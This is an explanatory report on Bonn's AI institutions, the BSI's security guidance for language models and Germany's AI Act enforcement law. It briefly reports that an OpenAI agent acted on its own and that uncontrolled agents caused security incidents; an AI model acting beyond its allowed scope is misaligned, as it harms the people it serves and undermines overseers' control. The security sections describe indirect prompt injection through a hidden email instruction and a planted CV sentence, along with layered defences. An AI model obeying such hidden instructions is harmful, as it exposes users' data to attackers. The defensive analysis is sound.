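# Bonn as a centre of AI security, regulation and machine-learning research in Germany

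## The AI institutions in Bonn and how they are connected

Bonn is a city of about 330,000 people on the Rhine, in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. It was the seat of West Germany's parliament and government from 1949, and most of both moved to Berlin after reunification. Many federal authorities remain, and three deal with artificial intelligence. The BSI (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, the Federal Office for Information Security) works on the security of AI systems. The Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency) is the main German enforcer of the European Union's AI law, and the Bundeskartellamt is the federal competition authority.

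The University of Bonn and Fraunhofer IAIS, an applied research institute in the neighbouring town of Sankt Augustin, are two of the four partners in the Lamarr Institute, one of Germany's publicly funded centres for machine learning.

### Why a former capital still has federal offices

West Germany's founders meant Bonn to be a temporary capital. In an interview for the Duitsland Instituut's *Wat er overblijft van de hoofdstad Bonn*, the historian Harald Biermann suspects that this counted against choosing Frankfurt, because a big city could have resisted a later return to Berlin far more strongly. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted for that return on 20 June 1991.

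The Bundestag set the terms three years later in the *Berlin/Bonn-Gesetz* (1994), the Berlin/Bonn Act. Its stated aim is a "permanent and fair" division of work between the two cities. The core of government goes to Berlin, while Bonn keeps political functions in listed fields, including research and technology, telecommunications, defence, the environment and development policy. A ministry may have its main seat in either city and should keep an office in the other. Across all ministries, most jobs should remain in Bonn.

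That last provision was not met. Early estimates cited by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (parliament's research service) were that 9,500 of about 23,000 ministry staff would move to Berlin. Many more jobs have left Bonn since. According to a 2023 federal report cited by the City of Bonn, 27 per cent of ministry jobs were in Bonn and 73 per cent in Berlin, which has had the majority since 2008. Six ministries still have their main seat in Bonn. Parliament would have to amend the Act to move all of them, according to another paper by its research service.

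The agencies below the ministries matter more for AI, and the Act moved federal bodies of this kind to Bonn as compensation. The Bundeskartellamt, then in Berlin, is first on the list. In its *Eckpunkte einer Zusatzvereinbarung zum Berlin/Bonn-Gesetz* (2024), the key points for a planned supplement to the Act, the federal building ministry (BMWSB) counts 18 authorities or parts of authorities that the Act moved to Bonn, and roughly ten more that have settled in the region since. It puts the compensation money at about 1.44 billion euros, which paid for 90 projects and more than 210 individual measures.

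Neither the BSI nor the Bundesnetzagentur appears in the Act, so it only loosely explains why they are in Bonn. The BSI was already there when the Act passed. The Bundesnetzagentur took over from the federal post ministry, which was based in Bonn until the government dissolved it at the end of 1997. Telecommunications is also one of the fields the Act reserves for the city.

### The three federal offices

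The BSI dates from 1991 and falls under the Federal Ministry of the Interior. Its task is to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on information systems, on behalf of government, business and the public. In November 2026 the Bundestag approved new powers for the security authorities against hacker attacks, as *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026) reports. The Bundesregierung's *Mehr Sicherheit im Internet* lists the BSI among the recipients, along with the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police.

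The BSI does a good part of its AI work in Saarbrücken, near the French border, rather than in Bonn. It has had a site on the campus of Saarland University there since 2021. According to *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (Kühn, 2025), a set of slides by a BSI official, the site has two AI units and about 30 staff. One unit handles security in AI, and the other handles assessment methods and technical support for consumer protection.

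The tasks Kühn lists for the BSI's AI staff are broad for a team of thirty. The staff study new threats to AI systems and develop countermeasures. They track AI-assisted attacks by criminals or states and look for ways to use AI in defence. They also write test criteria, build test tools, examine techniques for making AI systems explainable, advise the BSI's leadership on strategy, and sit on expert committees of the EU and NATO.

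The Bundesnetzagentur began work in 1998 as the regulator for telecommunications and post, and answers to the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs. It later took on energy and rail, and with them its present name. Its traditional job is to ensure that competitors get fair access to networks owned by one or a few companies. Since 29 July 2026, it has also been responsible for AI systems under the KI-MIG, the German law that names the authorities for the AI Act.

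The Bundeskartellamt, which also belongs to the economics ministry's portfolio, opened in West Berlin in 1958 and moved to Bonn in 1999. It reviews mergers, prosecutes cartels and acts against companies that abuse a dominant position, so its remit includes AI wherever a few firms control models, data or computing power that others need.

Besides these three, the building ministry's key points place the federal data protection commissioner, the armed forces' cyber command and the financial regulator in the region, and describe the resulting cybersecurity expertise as unique in Germany. The ministry agreed that text with the region as part of a case for further federal support, so the claim of uniqueness warrants some caution, though the institutions' locations are a matter of fact.

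### What a language model is and what the AI Act does

Much of what the BSI publishes on AI concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. A tokenizer first splits the text into units, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every unit that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the unit that actually follows slightly more probable. After enough rounds, the model will give "Bonn" a high probability after the words "The capital of West Germany was". To write an answer, the program picks a unit, adds it to the text and predicts again.

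Developers usually train the model further for a particular purpose. Kühn describes programming assistants, some of which are trained first on large quantities of text and then on source code. The basic procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. The model also receives its operator's instructions and outside material, such as an email to summarise, as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in the outside material.

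The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on AI. The duties it imposes depend mostly on what a system is for. The Act bans a few uses, including some forms of scoring people by their social behaviour. It classes others, such as hiring and border control, as high-risk and requires providers of these systems to manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Lighter transparency rules apply to chatbots, whose users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, while providers of spam filters have hardly any duties.

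The same language model can therefore fall under very different rules. A shop that uses it to draft product descriptions has few obligations, while a company that sells it as a tool for ranking job applicants must meet the rules for high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models, including large language models, have separate obligations, which the European Commission enforces itself. National authorities handle most other enforcement. They check that AI systems on the market comply with the law, a task the Act calls market surveillance.

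### The Lamarr Institute

Bonn's research side owes its present form to the federal government's 2018 AI strategy, under which the government funded a set of university centres, at first only as fixed-term projects. One of these was the Competence Center Machine Learning Rhine-Ruhr (ML2R). Its partners were TU Dortmund University, the University of Bonn and two institutes of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's large organisation for applied research: IAIS in Sankt Augustin, which works on data analysis and information systems, and IML in Dortmund, which works on logistics.

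An international panel evaluated the centre in 2021. On 1 July 2022 the centre became the Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, with the same four partners. It is named after Hedy Lamarr, the film actress who worked with the composer George Antheil during the Second World War to devise a method of secure radio transmission.

The federal research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia now fund the institute permanently, so it can appoint professors and plan work that outlasts a project grant. Four other centres, in Berlin, Munich, Tübingen and Dresden/Leipzig, have also moved to permanent funding. TU Dortmund University's *AI Competence Center Receives Permanent Funding* puts the combined public funding for the centres at up to 100 million euros a year.

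The University of Bonn's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025) puts funding for Lamarr alone at around 126 million euros by 2028, for professorships, research teams and programmes for young researchers at all its locations. If the count starts in mid-2022, that is roughly 20 million euros a year for four institutions.

The institute's research programme goes by the name "triangular AI". Katharina Morik, one of its four founding directors, describes this as AI that learns from data and also uses additional knowledge and contextual information. The third corner is easiest to see in an example. Take a robot that has to remove weeds from a field of sugar beet without damaging the crop:

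- The data are thousands of photographs in which people have marked each plant as beet or weed. From these the robot's software learns what the leaves of each look like.
- The knowledge is something any farmer could supply, namely that a machine sowed the beet in straight rows at nearly equal distances. A seedling halfway between two rows is probably a weed, whatever its leaves look like.
- The context is the situation on the day. If the farmer sowed three weeks ago and the spring was cold, the beet plants should still be small, and a large plant in the row is suspect.

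A system that uses all three should need fewer marked photographs than one that learns from pictures alone, and its operator can see part of the reason for a decision. The University of Bonn therefore connects the approach with saving resources and with explainable results. However, built-in knowledge helps only when it is right. On a field where the sowing machine slipped, the rule about rows would make the system less likely to recognise healthy beet. Somebody has to decide how much weight the software should give the rule when the picture contradicts it.

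The Lamarr Institute says it aims for machine learning that is powerful, trustworthy and resource-efficient, and its founding announcement mentions certification to ensure responsible use. "Trustworthy" can mean that a crop robot works reliably in bad light or that an auditor can inspect a hiring tool. The AI Act is mostly about cases like the hiring tool.

### Robots, other clusters and the ELLIS unit

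Several Bonn groups do work close to the sugar-beet example. PhenoRob is a Cluster of Excellence, a large German research alliance that wins its funding in a national competition. Its computer scientists, engineers and agricultural researchers develop autonomous robots for more sustainable farming. Christian Bauckhage, a Bonn computer scientist and Lamarr director, describes the purpose as building systems that fertilise more intelligently, harvest more efficiently and use irrigation better.

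A field robot has to work out its own position, separate plants from soil in the camera image, tell one species from another, decide what each plant needs and then move a tool to the right spot while the vehicle keeps moving. An error in an early step carries through to the last and leads to the loss of a plant. Researchers call this kind of work embodied AI, because the software controls a body that acts in the physical world. Mistakes tend to do less harm on farms than on roads or in hospitals, so farms are a fairly safe place to study it.

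Cyrill Stachniss is the spokesperson of the PhenoRob cluster. The Lamarr Institute's *Excellent and Interdisciplinary* also lists him as one of the institute's principal investigators for embodied AI, along with Maren Bennewitz, Jürgen Gall and Hermann Blum. Sven Behnke chairs that research area. PhenoRob was one of eight clusters for which the University of Bonn won funding in May 2025, more than any other university. The current funding round began in January 2026 and runs for seven years. It provides 539 million euros a year for 70 clusters across Germany, an average of 7.7 million each.

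Lamarr researchers also work in other clusters. In the Hausdorff Center for Mathematics, they study optimisation problems with uses in network design and logistics. Others apply machine learning to astronomy and particle physics. CASA, the only cybersecurity cluster on the institute's list, belongs to Ruhr University Bochum, and Lamarr takes part through Matthew Smith. It is a little surprising that the cluster does not belong to Bonn, which presents itself as a cybersecurity location. The University of Bonn does, however, offer bachelor's and master's degrees in the subject.

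The newest addition is the North Rhine-Westphalia unit of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, which links AI research groups across Europe through local units. ELLIS approved the unit in 2026. University of Bonn's *ELLIS Approves New AI Unit in NRW* (2026) lists eight founding institutions, which are the universities of Aachen, Bielefeld, Bochum, Bonn, Cologne, Dortmund and Paderborn, and the research centre in Jülich. Gall, the Bonn professor from PhenoRob, coordinates the unit, which is planned to include more than 40 principal investigators and over 300 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers.

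The unit mainly studies open foundation models. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as a language model, that others adapt to their own tasks. The researchers want to learn how to train such models openly, make them more reliable and adapt them safely to new fields. They also plan to work on AI for healthcare, autonomous systems and critical infrastructure, where rare events matter and a wrong answer can do harm.

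Jülich gives the unit access to JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer, which can perform a billion billion calculations per second. Universities seldom have such a machine. Training a large model depends mainly on access to one, so the plan is credible at least in that respect. The announcement gives no figure for how much time on JUPITER the unit will get.

### Which links are on record

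The research bodies are formally connected, often through the same few people. TU Dortmund University describes Bauckhage as the Lamarr director from Fraunhofer IAIS, and the University of Bonn describes him as one of its computer science professors. Gall belongs to PhenoRob and Lamarr and coordinates the ELLIS unit, which builds on Lamarr. Fraunhofer IAIS is not one of the unit's founders and is connected to it only through Lamarr.

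There is less evidence of links between the federal offices and these institutes. The BSI took part in a project led by Fraunhofer IAIS on certifying AI systems. Kühn lists close exchange with universities and research centres as a BSI goal, but only for its Saarbrücken site. The joint publications on his slides are with partners abroad, including the British, American, Australian and French cybersecurity agencies. His presentation was about international cooperation, so the absence of Bonn partners from the slides is only weak evidence that the BSI has none.

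The building ministry's key points list the offices, Fraunhofer and the region's universities, and describe an already high degree of networking, but they name no joint AI project. The most concrete connection in that passage is through staff, as the federal university of public administration in Brühl, south of Cologne, trains specialists in digital administration and cybersecurity for federal service. The text mentions no link between the AI institutes and the Bundesnetzagentur or the Bundeskartellamt beyond their shared location.

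The region has proposed a firmer arrangement, a "Cyber-Campus" with a training centre, a programme for schools, an innovation centre and space to demonstrate German technology. The federal side welcomed these elements in April 2024 but postponed decisions on their priority and funding. AI appears once in the plan, as a topic the partners might include to inform the wider public rather than as a subject for joint research.

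The supplementary agreement meant to settle such matters has been delayed. In *Eckpunkte Zusatzvereinbarung zum Berlin/Bonn-Gesetz*, Liminski (2024), the state's minister for federal affairs, expected a deal by the end of 2024. But the federal legislative period ended early, and on 24 January 2025 the parties signed a letter of intent instead. The City of Bonn describes the letter as a record of results for the next government to take up. In *Bonn's Mayor Katja Dörner on the Berlin/Bonn Act in the coalition agreement*, the city reports that this government's coalition agreement, presented in April 2025, commits it to concluding the supplementary agreement.

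## How the BSI advises organisations to secure language models

The BSI published its first paper on language models on 15 May 2023, about half a year after chatbots became a constant subject in the news. The BSI (2023) wrote it for authorities and companies considering these models for their work, and added some pointers for developers. It wanted to make readers aware of the risks and show them possible countermeasures.

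In July 2023 the agency followed with a formal warning about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the model will read later, such as a web page or an email. The BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023) describes this as an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models that form part of a larger application. The weakness comes from the way the models work, so a provider cannot fix it with an ordinary software update.

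The BSI has since expanded the first paper, and *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025) describes its revisions. In April 2024 the BSI moved all countermeasures into one chapter, because some of them help against several risks, and added a table that matches measures to risks. The January 2025 edition also covers image and video generators. The agency intends to include further types, such as audio generators, according to its web page for that edition (BSI, *Generative AI Models*, 2025).

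The BSI used a language model to help translate the 2025 edition into English. The paper explains that the BSI considered this safe because confidentiality was not a concern for a text that would be published anyway, and because staff proofread the translation for errors. Readers should reason in a similar way before using a model themselves.

### The 28 risks and who should act on them

The 2025 edition describes 28 risks and sorts them by origin. Nine arise in ordinary use, without malicious intent. A company may depend on a provider whose security measures it cannot influence, and confidential text may reach that provider. The model may invent facts or write insecure code, and users may trust its fluent output too much, a tendency known as automation bias.

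Alt and colleagues list seven risks from misuse, where the model works as designed but its user has bad intentions, including forged content, impersonation and help with malware. One of their examples concerns programming assistants, which sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker who notices that a model often invents the same name can, without tampering with the model, publish a harmful package under that name and wait for a programmer to follow the recommendation.

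The other twelve are attacks on the model or the system around it. Five are forms of poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data, the model's internal numbers or a database the model uses. Four are privacy attacks, which extract training data, stored documents or a working copy of the model. Three are evasion attacks, in which a crafted input, such as an email with hidden instructions, makes a finished model behave in a way its operator did not intend.

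The paper has a separate chapter on countermeasures. Besides the table that assigns them to risks, it shows at which stage of a model's life, from planning to daily use, each risk matters. It also distinguishes developers, operators and users, and its definition of a developer includes anyone who configures a chatbot with standing instructions. A company that buys a finished model and writes a page of instructions for it therefore takes on part of the developer's role.

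Some countermeasures bring risks of their own. To reduce invented answers, an operator can give the model reliable documents to consult, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. But an attacker who places a false document among them can steer the answers. Every added component therefore needs its own check, and working through the table once is not enough. Alt and colleagues also warn that risks may remain after an organisation has applied every measure, and that it could remove some of these only by limiting what the model can do.

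### Why a hidden instruction in an email can work

An employee might ask an assistant every morning to summarise new messages. The assistant is a language model with software that lets it search the mailbox, open company documents and send replies. One message looks like a routine enquiry from a supplier, but it contains an instruction, invisible to a human reader, for the assistant to send certain documents to an outside address.

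The operator's standing instructions, the employee's request and the messages all reach the model in one stream of text. Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A database, for instance, can accept a customer's entry through a channel whose contents it never executes. A language model has no such channel. It interprets all inputs in the same manner, as Alt and colleagues put it, and does not distinguish instructions from other text.

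The operator can put markers around each email and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. This helps, but the markers are also text, and training only makes the model more likely to follow them. An attacker can keep trying different wordings until one works.

The form of a sentence is not a reliable sign of an attack either. Legitimate emails often contain requests ("please send me the drawings by Friday"), and the employee may want the assistant to act on some of them. To recognise the attack, the model would need information about who is allowed to ask for what, which the text alone does not contain.

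A plain chatbot would produce a strange summary, but here the software carries out what the model writes, so documents leave the company. Alt and colleagues mention that an application that can act on a model's output by itself could make unwanted purchases or send or delete emails.

### Zero trust and the guide to evasion attacks

The BSI and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, have written a joint paper that applies the idea of zero trust to language models. Zero trust is a security design that trusts no user, component or output by default and gives each only the access it needs. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) highlights limited access rights, transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions. Uniandes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, a summary from a Colombian university, lists six principles.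 For the email assistant they could mean the following:

- Authentication and authorisation: the assistant has its own account, which can read new messages but cannot open the company's documents, because a summary does not require them.
- Input and output restrictions: the software strips out invisible text before the model reads a message, and it blocks replies to unknown addresses.
- Sandboxing: the model processes each message in an isolated environment, so an instruction in one message cannot affect the handling of the others.
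- Monitoring, reporting and controlling: the system logs every action and halts the assistant if it suddenly tries to send ten files.
- Threat intelligence: the security team follows reports of new attacks and adjusts its filters and tests.
- Awareness: the employee knows that somebody may have manipulated a summary, and whom to tell if it looks odd.

Limiting access rights provides most of the protection in this case. If the assistant cannot open the documents, the attack fails even when the model follows the hidden instruction.

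In November 2025 the BSI published a more practical guide to countering evasion attacks, for developers and IT managers who run a ready-made model such as OpenAI's GPT. *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025) lists the guide's main measures, including filters for malicious content, secure system prompts, tests with simulated attacks and explicit confirmation by the user before the system acts. A checklist and several use cases show how to implement these measures.

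The guide also proposes a basic starting set of measures. According to ayedo's *BSI*, a company blog post, these are minimal privileges for the model's actions, labels for data and actions, and structured prompts. In the example, a structured prompt would put the email in a clearly marked field, and a label would record that the text came from outside the company. The software could then follow a fixed rule, independent of the model's judgement, to send nothing without the employee's approval while the input contains outside text. She would see the unfamiliar address and the attachments, and could refuse.

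According to the abstract in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), the BSI compiled the guide from public sources and sees its added value mainly in the systematic approach. The guide concentrates on defence, also according to the abstract, because attackers can vary their goal, disguise, entry point and target within the system, which creates too many possible attacks to deal with one at a time.

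### No complete defence, and what follows for agents

The BSI admits that "there is no single bullet proof solution for mitigating evasion attacks", according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. The article also describes two attacks on leading companies' products. Google's Gemini leaked data after it processed a manipulated calendar entry, and hidden instructions in an email compromised ChatGPT's Deep Research function. The guide's measures make attacks harder and limit the damage but do not guarantee immunity.

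Even a good filter is not enough on its own. In a hypothetical case where it stops 99 out of 100 hidden instructions, an attacker who sends 300 different messages can expect three to get through. Adding an equally good, independent safeguard would reduce this to 0.03, which is the argument for using several layers. In practice, the layers are seldom independent. For example, a filter that is itself a language model may fail on the same wording as the assistant.

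Some attacks also need no special access. A hidden sentence could make the assistant leave a message out of the summary or report a wrong deadline. The employee then acts on false information, and a filter on outgoing mail doesn't detect the attack because no file leaves the company.

The problem is greater for autonomous agents, which carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. They read more outside material than an email assistant does and can usually act on it in more ways. Kühn, presenting the zero-trust paper, calls blind trust in a model's output dangerous and advises against fully autonomous operation without human oversight.

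Following that advice makes an agent less appealing, and it is harder than it sounds. Somebody who has to approve 200 actions a day will soon approve them without reading them. Alt and colleagues also point out that a user may be unable to tell that a hidden instruction influenced an output. It is probably more realistic to reserve approval for costly or irreversible actions and to withhold any access the agent does not need.

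### What a criteria catalogue can do

Guidance lets readers choose which measures to take, and a customer cannot easily tell what a provider has done with it. A criteria catalogue sets out requirements that an auditor can check one by one, so the customer gets an independent assessment and can compare services.

The BSI's AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue, or AIC4, dates from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. The BSI's *Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a first basis for professional users to assess the security of cloud-based AI services. The catalogue was an early result of a centre of excellence that the agency founded in 2019 to coordinate criteria, methods and tools for testing AI. The BSI says it revises the criteria regularly.

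The BSI writes the AIC4 criteria, and qualified auditors apply them. If the email assistant runs in a provider's cloud, the company using it cannot inspect the provider's data or test records, but an auditor can request them and report the findings. AIC4 is not legally binding by itself, so providers will mostly undergo audits because customers ask for them. A customer could also make the criteria binding on a provider by writing them into a contract.

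The BSI has binding powers in general IT security. Companies in Germany have faced stricter requirements since December 2025, when the country put the EU's NIS-2 cybersecurity directive into effect. In Unternehmen-heute's *BSI beklagt Defizite beim Basisschutz vor Cyberangriffen*, BSI president Claudia Plattner says the agency monitors operators of critical infrastructure and has already opened proceedings to impose fines.

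Auditing AI also has technical limits. Standards for conventional software do not transfer directly to systems that learn from data. Some methods calculate an explanation of a model's decision after it is made, but in a 2025 white paper the BSI identified problems that limit their use in assessments. The BSI wrote the paper partly for experts working out how to put the AI Act into practice.

The test conditions also depend on the use. The BSI has worked with Germany's association of technical inspection agencies since 2019 on requirements for AI in transport. For example, a car has to recognise a traffic sign even if it is dirty or damaged, which a catalogue for cloud services would not cover.

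### Joint papers and a list of ingredients for AI

Much of the BSI's guidance has foreign co-authors. Kühn lists 2023 guidelines on developing secure AI systems, led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the American agency CISA. They are for providers of any system that uses AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre led a 2024 paper on using AI safely, for organisations in general. ANSSI led a 2025 analysis of cyber risks that covers the AI supply chain and includes checklists. The BSI and ANSSI also wrote recommendations for managers and developers on programming assistants. Their zero-trust paper is for system architects, operators and authorities.

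A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components. If someone finds a flaw in one component, operators can look up whether they use it. The BSI and its G7 partners have developed a shared vision of such a list for AI systems. It covers the properties the list needs, its minimum elements and the next steps towards using it in practice.

A list of program libraries would not be enough, because a model's behaviour also depends on its data and its internal numbers. For the email assistant, a useful list would name:

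- the model, its version and the source of its internal numbers
- the data for its original training and any later training
- other models that helped to train it or that prepare its input
- any document collections it consults

Alt and colleagues also see openings for poisoning in these places. They note that so many people and companies handle a shared model that a weakness can be hard to trace to its author. A list would make tracing easier, but it would do little about the hidden instruction in the email, which enters only once the system is running.

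### The 2026 situation report

The BSI's yearly IT security report shows how quickly the conditions for this advice are changing. The agency presented the 2026 edition on 19 November (GRÜN DIGITAL, *BSI-Bericht mahnt*, 2026). The edition covers July 2025 to June 2026 (BSI, *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026*, 2026).

The BSI rates the situation as "tense to critical", after "tense" the year before. It attributes the change to developments in AI and to exploitation attacks, in which intruders make direct use of a flaw in software or a system. The BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026) gives these figures:

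| Measure | Change from the previous period |
|---|---|
| BSI Cyber Index (2024 = 100) | up 50%, to an average of 170 |
| Vulnerable attack surface | up 117% |
| Scans for vulnerabilities | up 57% |
| Exploitation attacks | up 48% |
| New vulnerabilities and weaknesses | up 35% |
| New malware variants sent by email | down 20% |

The index needs to be interpreted with some care because the BSI published it for the first time this year and it combines attack surface, attacks and damage in one number. Much higher ransom payments in individual cases also noticeably affected it. These figures do not measure the use of AI directly, since a scan can look much the same whether a person or an agent started it. The link to AI is based on the BSI's assessment that agents now find vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them and combine several into new routes of attack.

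This differs sharply from the agency's view in January 2025, when Alt and colleagues saw no evidence that language models had noticeably increased the amount of malware. They thought expert knowledge was the limiting factor and that AI could hardly replace it. The fall in emailed malware is consistent with their view on quantity, but their judgement about expertise was out of date within two years. Organisations that rely on the 2025 edition should take this into account when reading its section on malware.

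The BSI also finds that many organisations greatly overestimate their ability to withstand attacks. In December 2026 Plattner said that the largest listed companies usually know what they are doing, while smaller firms often lack staff and knowledge. According to Unternehmen-heute, she named network separation, security updates and password handling as weak points. These matter for language models too, because a hijacked email assistant can reach much further in a network without internal barriers.

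The opposition Green parliamentary group calls the situation critical. GRÜN DIGITAL blames the government for overdue laws and unclear responsibilities, and calls on it to strengthen the BSI.

### Plattner's criticism of AI providers

In August 2026 the BSI and the domestic intelligence service warned of growing dangers from powerful AI systems after an OpenAI agent acted on its own. Both agencies also saw opportunities in the technology (n-tv, *Sicherheitsbehörden warnen vor Bedrohung durch mächtige KI-Systeme*, 2026).

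In October, Plattner was blunter, telling *Der Spiegel* that AI companies give far too little attention to the security of their systems and lack the commitment and seriousness to prevent problems, according to Unternehmen-heute's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*. Her criticism covered all large providers, in the United States and in China.

She pointed to the series of security incidents caused by uncontrolled agents. These incidents support her concern, but the published account names none of them and does not compare companies, so it is weak evidence for an accusation against every large provider.

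Plattner wants providers to prevent uncontrolled attacks by their products or answer for the consequences, and she raised the possibility of legal liability. She considers voluntary commitments insufficient, as Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) also reports. In her view, regulation has to start with technical questions about what kind of AI it is, who owns it, who gave it its task and what it may do. She also wants a body that checks whether companies follow the rules.

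A company that applies zero trust has to answer much the same questions for its own assistant. They are harder to answer on the open internet, because a website would need some way to verify what a visiting agent declares about itself, and criminals would have a strong incentive to lie.

The demand would also shift some of the burden of securing models to providers, because liability would give them a financial reason to do more. Most of the BSI's guidance tells organisations how to manage weaknesses in models they did not build, and Alt and colleagues acknowledge that customers often have no say in how a provider develops or secures a model. Unternehmen-heute reports no reply from any provider and does not say which body Plattner wants to carry out the checks.

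## Enforcing AI law and founding a national AI safety institute

Germany already has part of what Plattner is asking for. Under the KI-MIG, several authorities can now check AI systems on the German market. The AI Act required member states to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, so the law came almost a year late.

AISI Germany, the national AI safety institute, began work a month after the law. It studies the most advanced models but has no enforcement powers. The Bundeskartellamt can act against AI companies only under competition law, and it has twice found that it had no power to review a deal.

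### How three AI systems reach three different authorities

The KI-MIG divides the work by what a system does and who uses it. The final text appears in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt) as the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

The Bundesnetzagentur is responsible for AI tools wherever the law does not name another authority, as with a tool that ranks job applicants. The agency can demand documents, test the tool remotely through its programming interface, and make the provider correct it or take it off the market.

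BaFin, the federal financial regulator, is responsible for AI systems that are directly connected to the regulated business of the firms it supervises, such as a bank's model for deciding who gets a loan. It also checks the AI systems of large banks that the European Central Bank otherwise supervises. A bank's hiring tool would presumably fall under the Bundesnetzagentur, because recruitment is not a financial service.

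The AI market surveillance chamber, a separate body within the Bundesnetzagentur, handles high-risk AI systems in law enforcement, migration and border control, the courts and democratic processes. These include systems that help the Federal Police assess travellers at the border.

A small change in who uses an AI system, or in what product, can put a different authority in charge. If a state university used the hiring tool, an authority of that state would be responsible. The chamber likewise does not oversee a state police force's systems. The authority that already checks a toy or medical device also oversees any AI in it. The oddest rule is that the Bundesnetzagentur may act against federal tax authorities only with the finance ministry's consent. If the two cannot agree in time, the ministry takes over the case, even though it would be judging offices in its own portfolio.

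### The market surveillance chamber

The president of the Bundesnetzagentur chairs the chamber, and the agency's vice-presidents fill the other two seats. The three members decide by simple majority. The chamber uses the agency's staff and money, but employees answer only to its members while working for it.

The law makes the chamber fully independent and forbids it to seek or accept instructions, while the digital ministry oversees the agency's other AI work. The separation makes sense because the chamber checks the state, and a government might not want anyone to stop a border system it has just paid for. But the chamber's members also run the agency, which answers to ministries, so their independence depends partly on how well they keep the two roles apart.

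The chamber reports to the Bundestag every year. Its first report, for 2026, is due by 31 March 2027. The chamber is not allowed to review the authorisation of a particular use, such as permission for the police to use live face recognition to look for a suspect.

### Complaints, coordination and a place to test

A job applicant who suspects that software unfairly rejected her can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, which runs a central complaints office. The office forwards cases that other authorities are responsible for and tells the complainant where they have gone. The KI-MIG also extends whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act, such as an employee of the company that built the software.

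A coordination and competence centre at the agency helps the other authorities with difficult cases when they ask. It also tries to get them to answer common legal questions consistently, and can set up a committee of federal and state authorities for this purpose.

The Bundesnetzagentur must also run at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can develop and test an AI system before they sell it. According to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), staff will help participants work out which requirements apply to them and how to correct problems. The sandbox is mainly for smaller companies. Universities, research institutes and their spin-offs also get priority access if their work is close to application, so Bonn's research groups could benefit.

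Companies can also test high-risk systems under real conditions outside the sandbox if the responsible authority approves the plan. The KI Bundesverband's *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), an industry association's summary of the draft law, highlights that a plan counts as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days, a rule kept in the final law. This protects companies from delays, but an overworked authority could approve a test that nobody has examined.

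### What the law gives the BSI to do

The BSI checks whether high-risk systems are secure, but under the KI-MIG it cannot take them off the market. For example, an applicant could hide a sentence in her CV that instructs the hiring tool to rank her first, the same kind of attack as the hidden instruction in an email. If the BSI suspects that the provider has done too little to prevent this, it informs the Bundesnetzagentur, which examines whether to act and reports the result to the BSI.

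The two offices also write joint specifications for testing the cybersecurity of high-risk systems. BaFin writes its own specifications for banks and insurers, in agreement with both offices. In its statement to parliament, the BSI (2026) called its cooperation with the Bundesnetzagentur the core of the bill.

The BSI's one licensing task is to decide whether an independent testing body may assess biometric systems, once the national accreditation body has evaluated that body. The law formally assigns all these tasks to the authority that will enforce the EU's Cyber Resilience Act in Germany, and the BSI performs them until the government names that authority.

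### Fines, staff and costs

Under the AI Act, a large company can face a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice. For most other breaches, the limits are 15 million euros or 3 per cent. The KI-MIG adds fines of up to 50,000 euros for further offences, such as withholding documents from an authority or refusing to explain to a rejected applicant what part an AI system played in the decision.

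Each authority imposes fines in its own field. For example, BaFin would handle the case if a bank broke the rules when using AI to check creditworthiness, according to *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland steht*, a newsletter from the compliance firm DZ CompliancePartner.

Public bodies pay no fines. The chamber can order changes to the border system, but it must first notify the authority that supervises the Federal Police and give it time to respond. The chamber can skip this step in an emergency for most public bodies, but not for law enforcement authorities.

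The government estimated the staff needed in its bill of March 2026, the Bundesregierung's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026):

| Authority | Additional posts |
|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur, specialist tasks | 33.2 |
| Bundesnetzagentur, support functions | 9.8 |
| BSI | 13 |
| ZITiS, which develops technology for the security authorities | 8 |
| Federal institute for occupational safety | 5 |

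These are estimates of need, and the actual number of posts depends on each year's budget. Forty-three people is not many for an agency that has to supervise AI in hiring, schools and critical infrastructure, run a sandbox, answer complaints and coordinate everybody else. According to the bill, the total cost to the administration is about 49 million euros a year, of which the states and municipalities bear 33 million.

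### The objection that powers are too scattered

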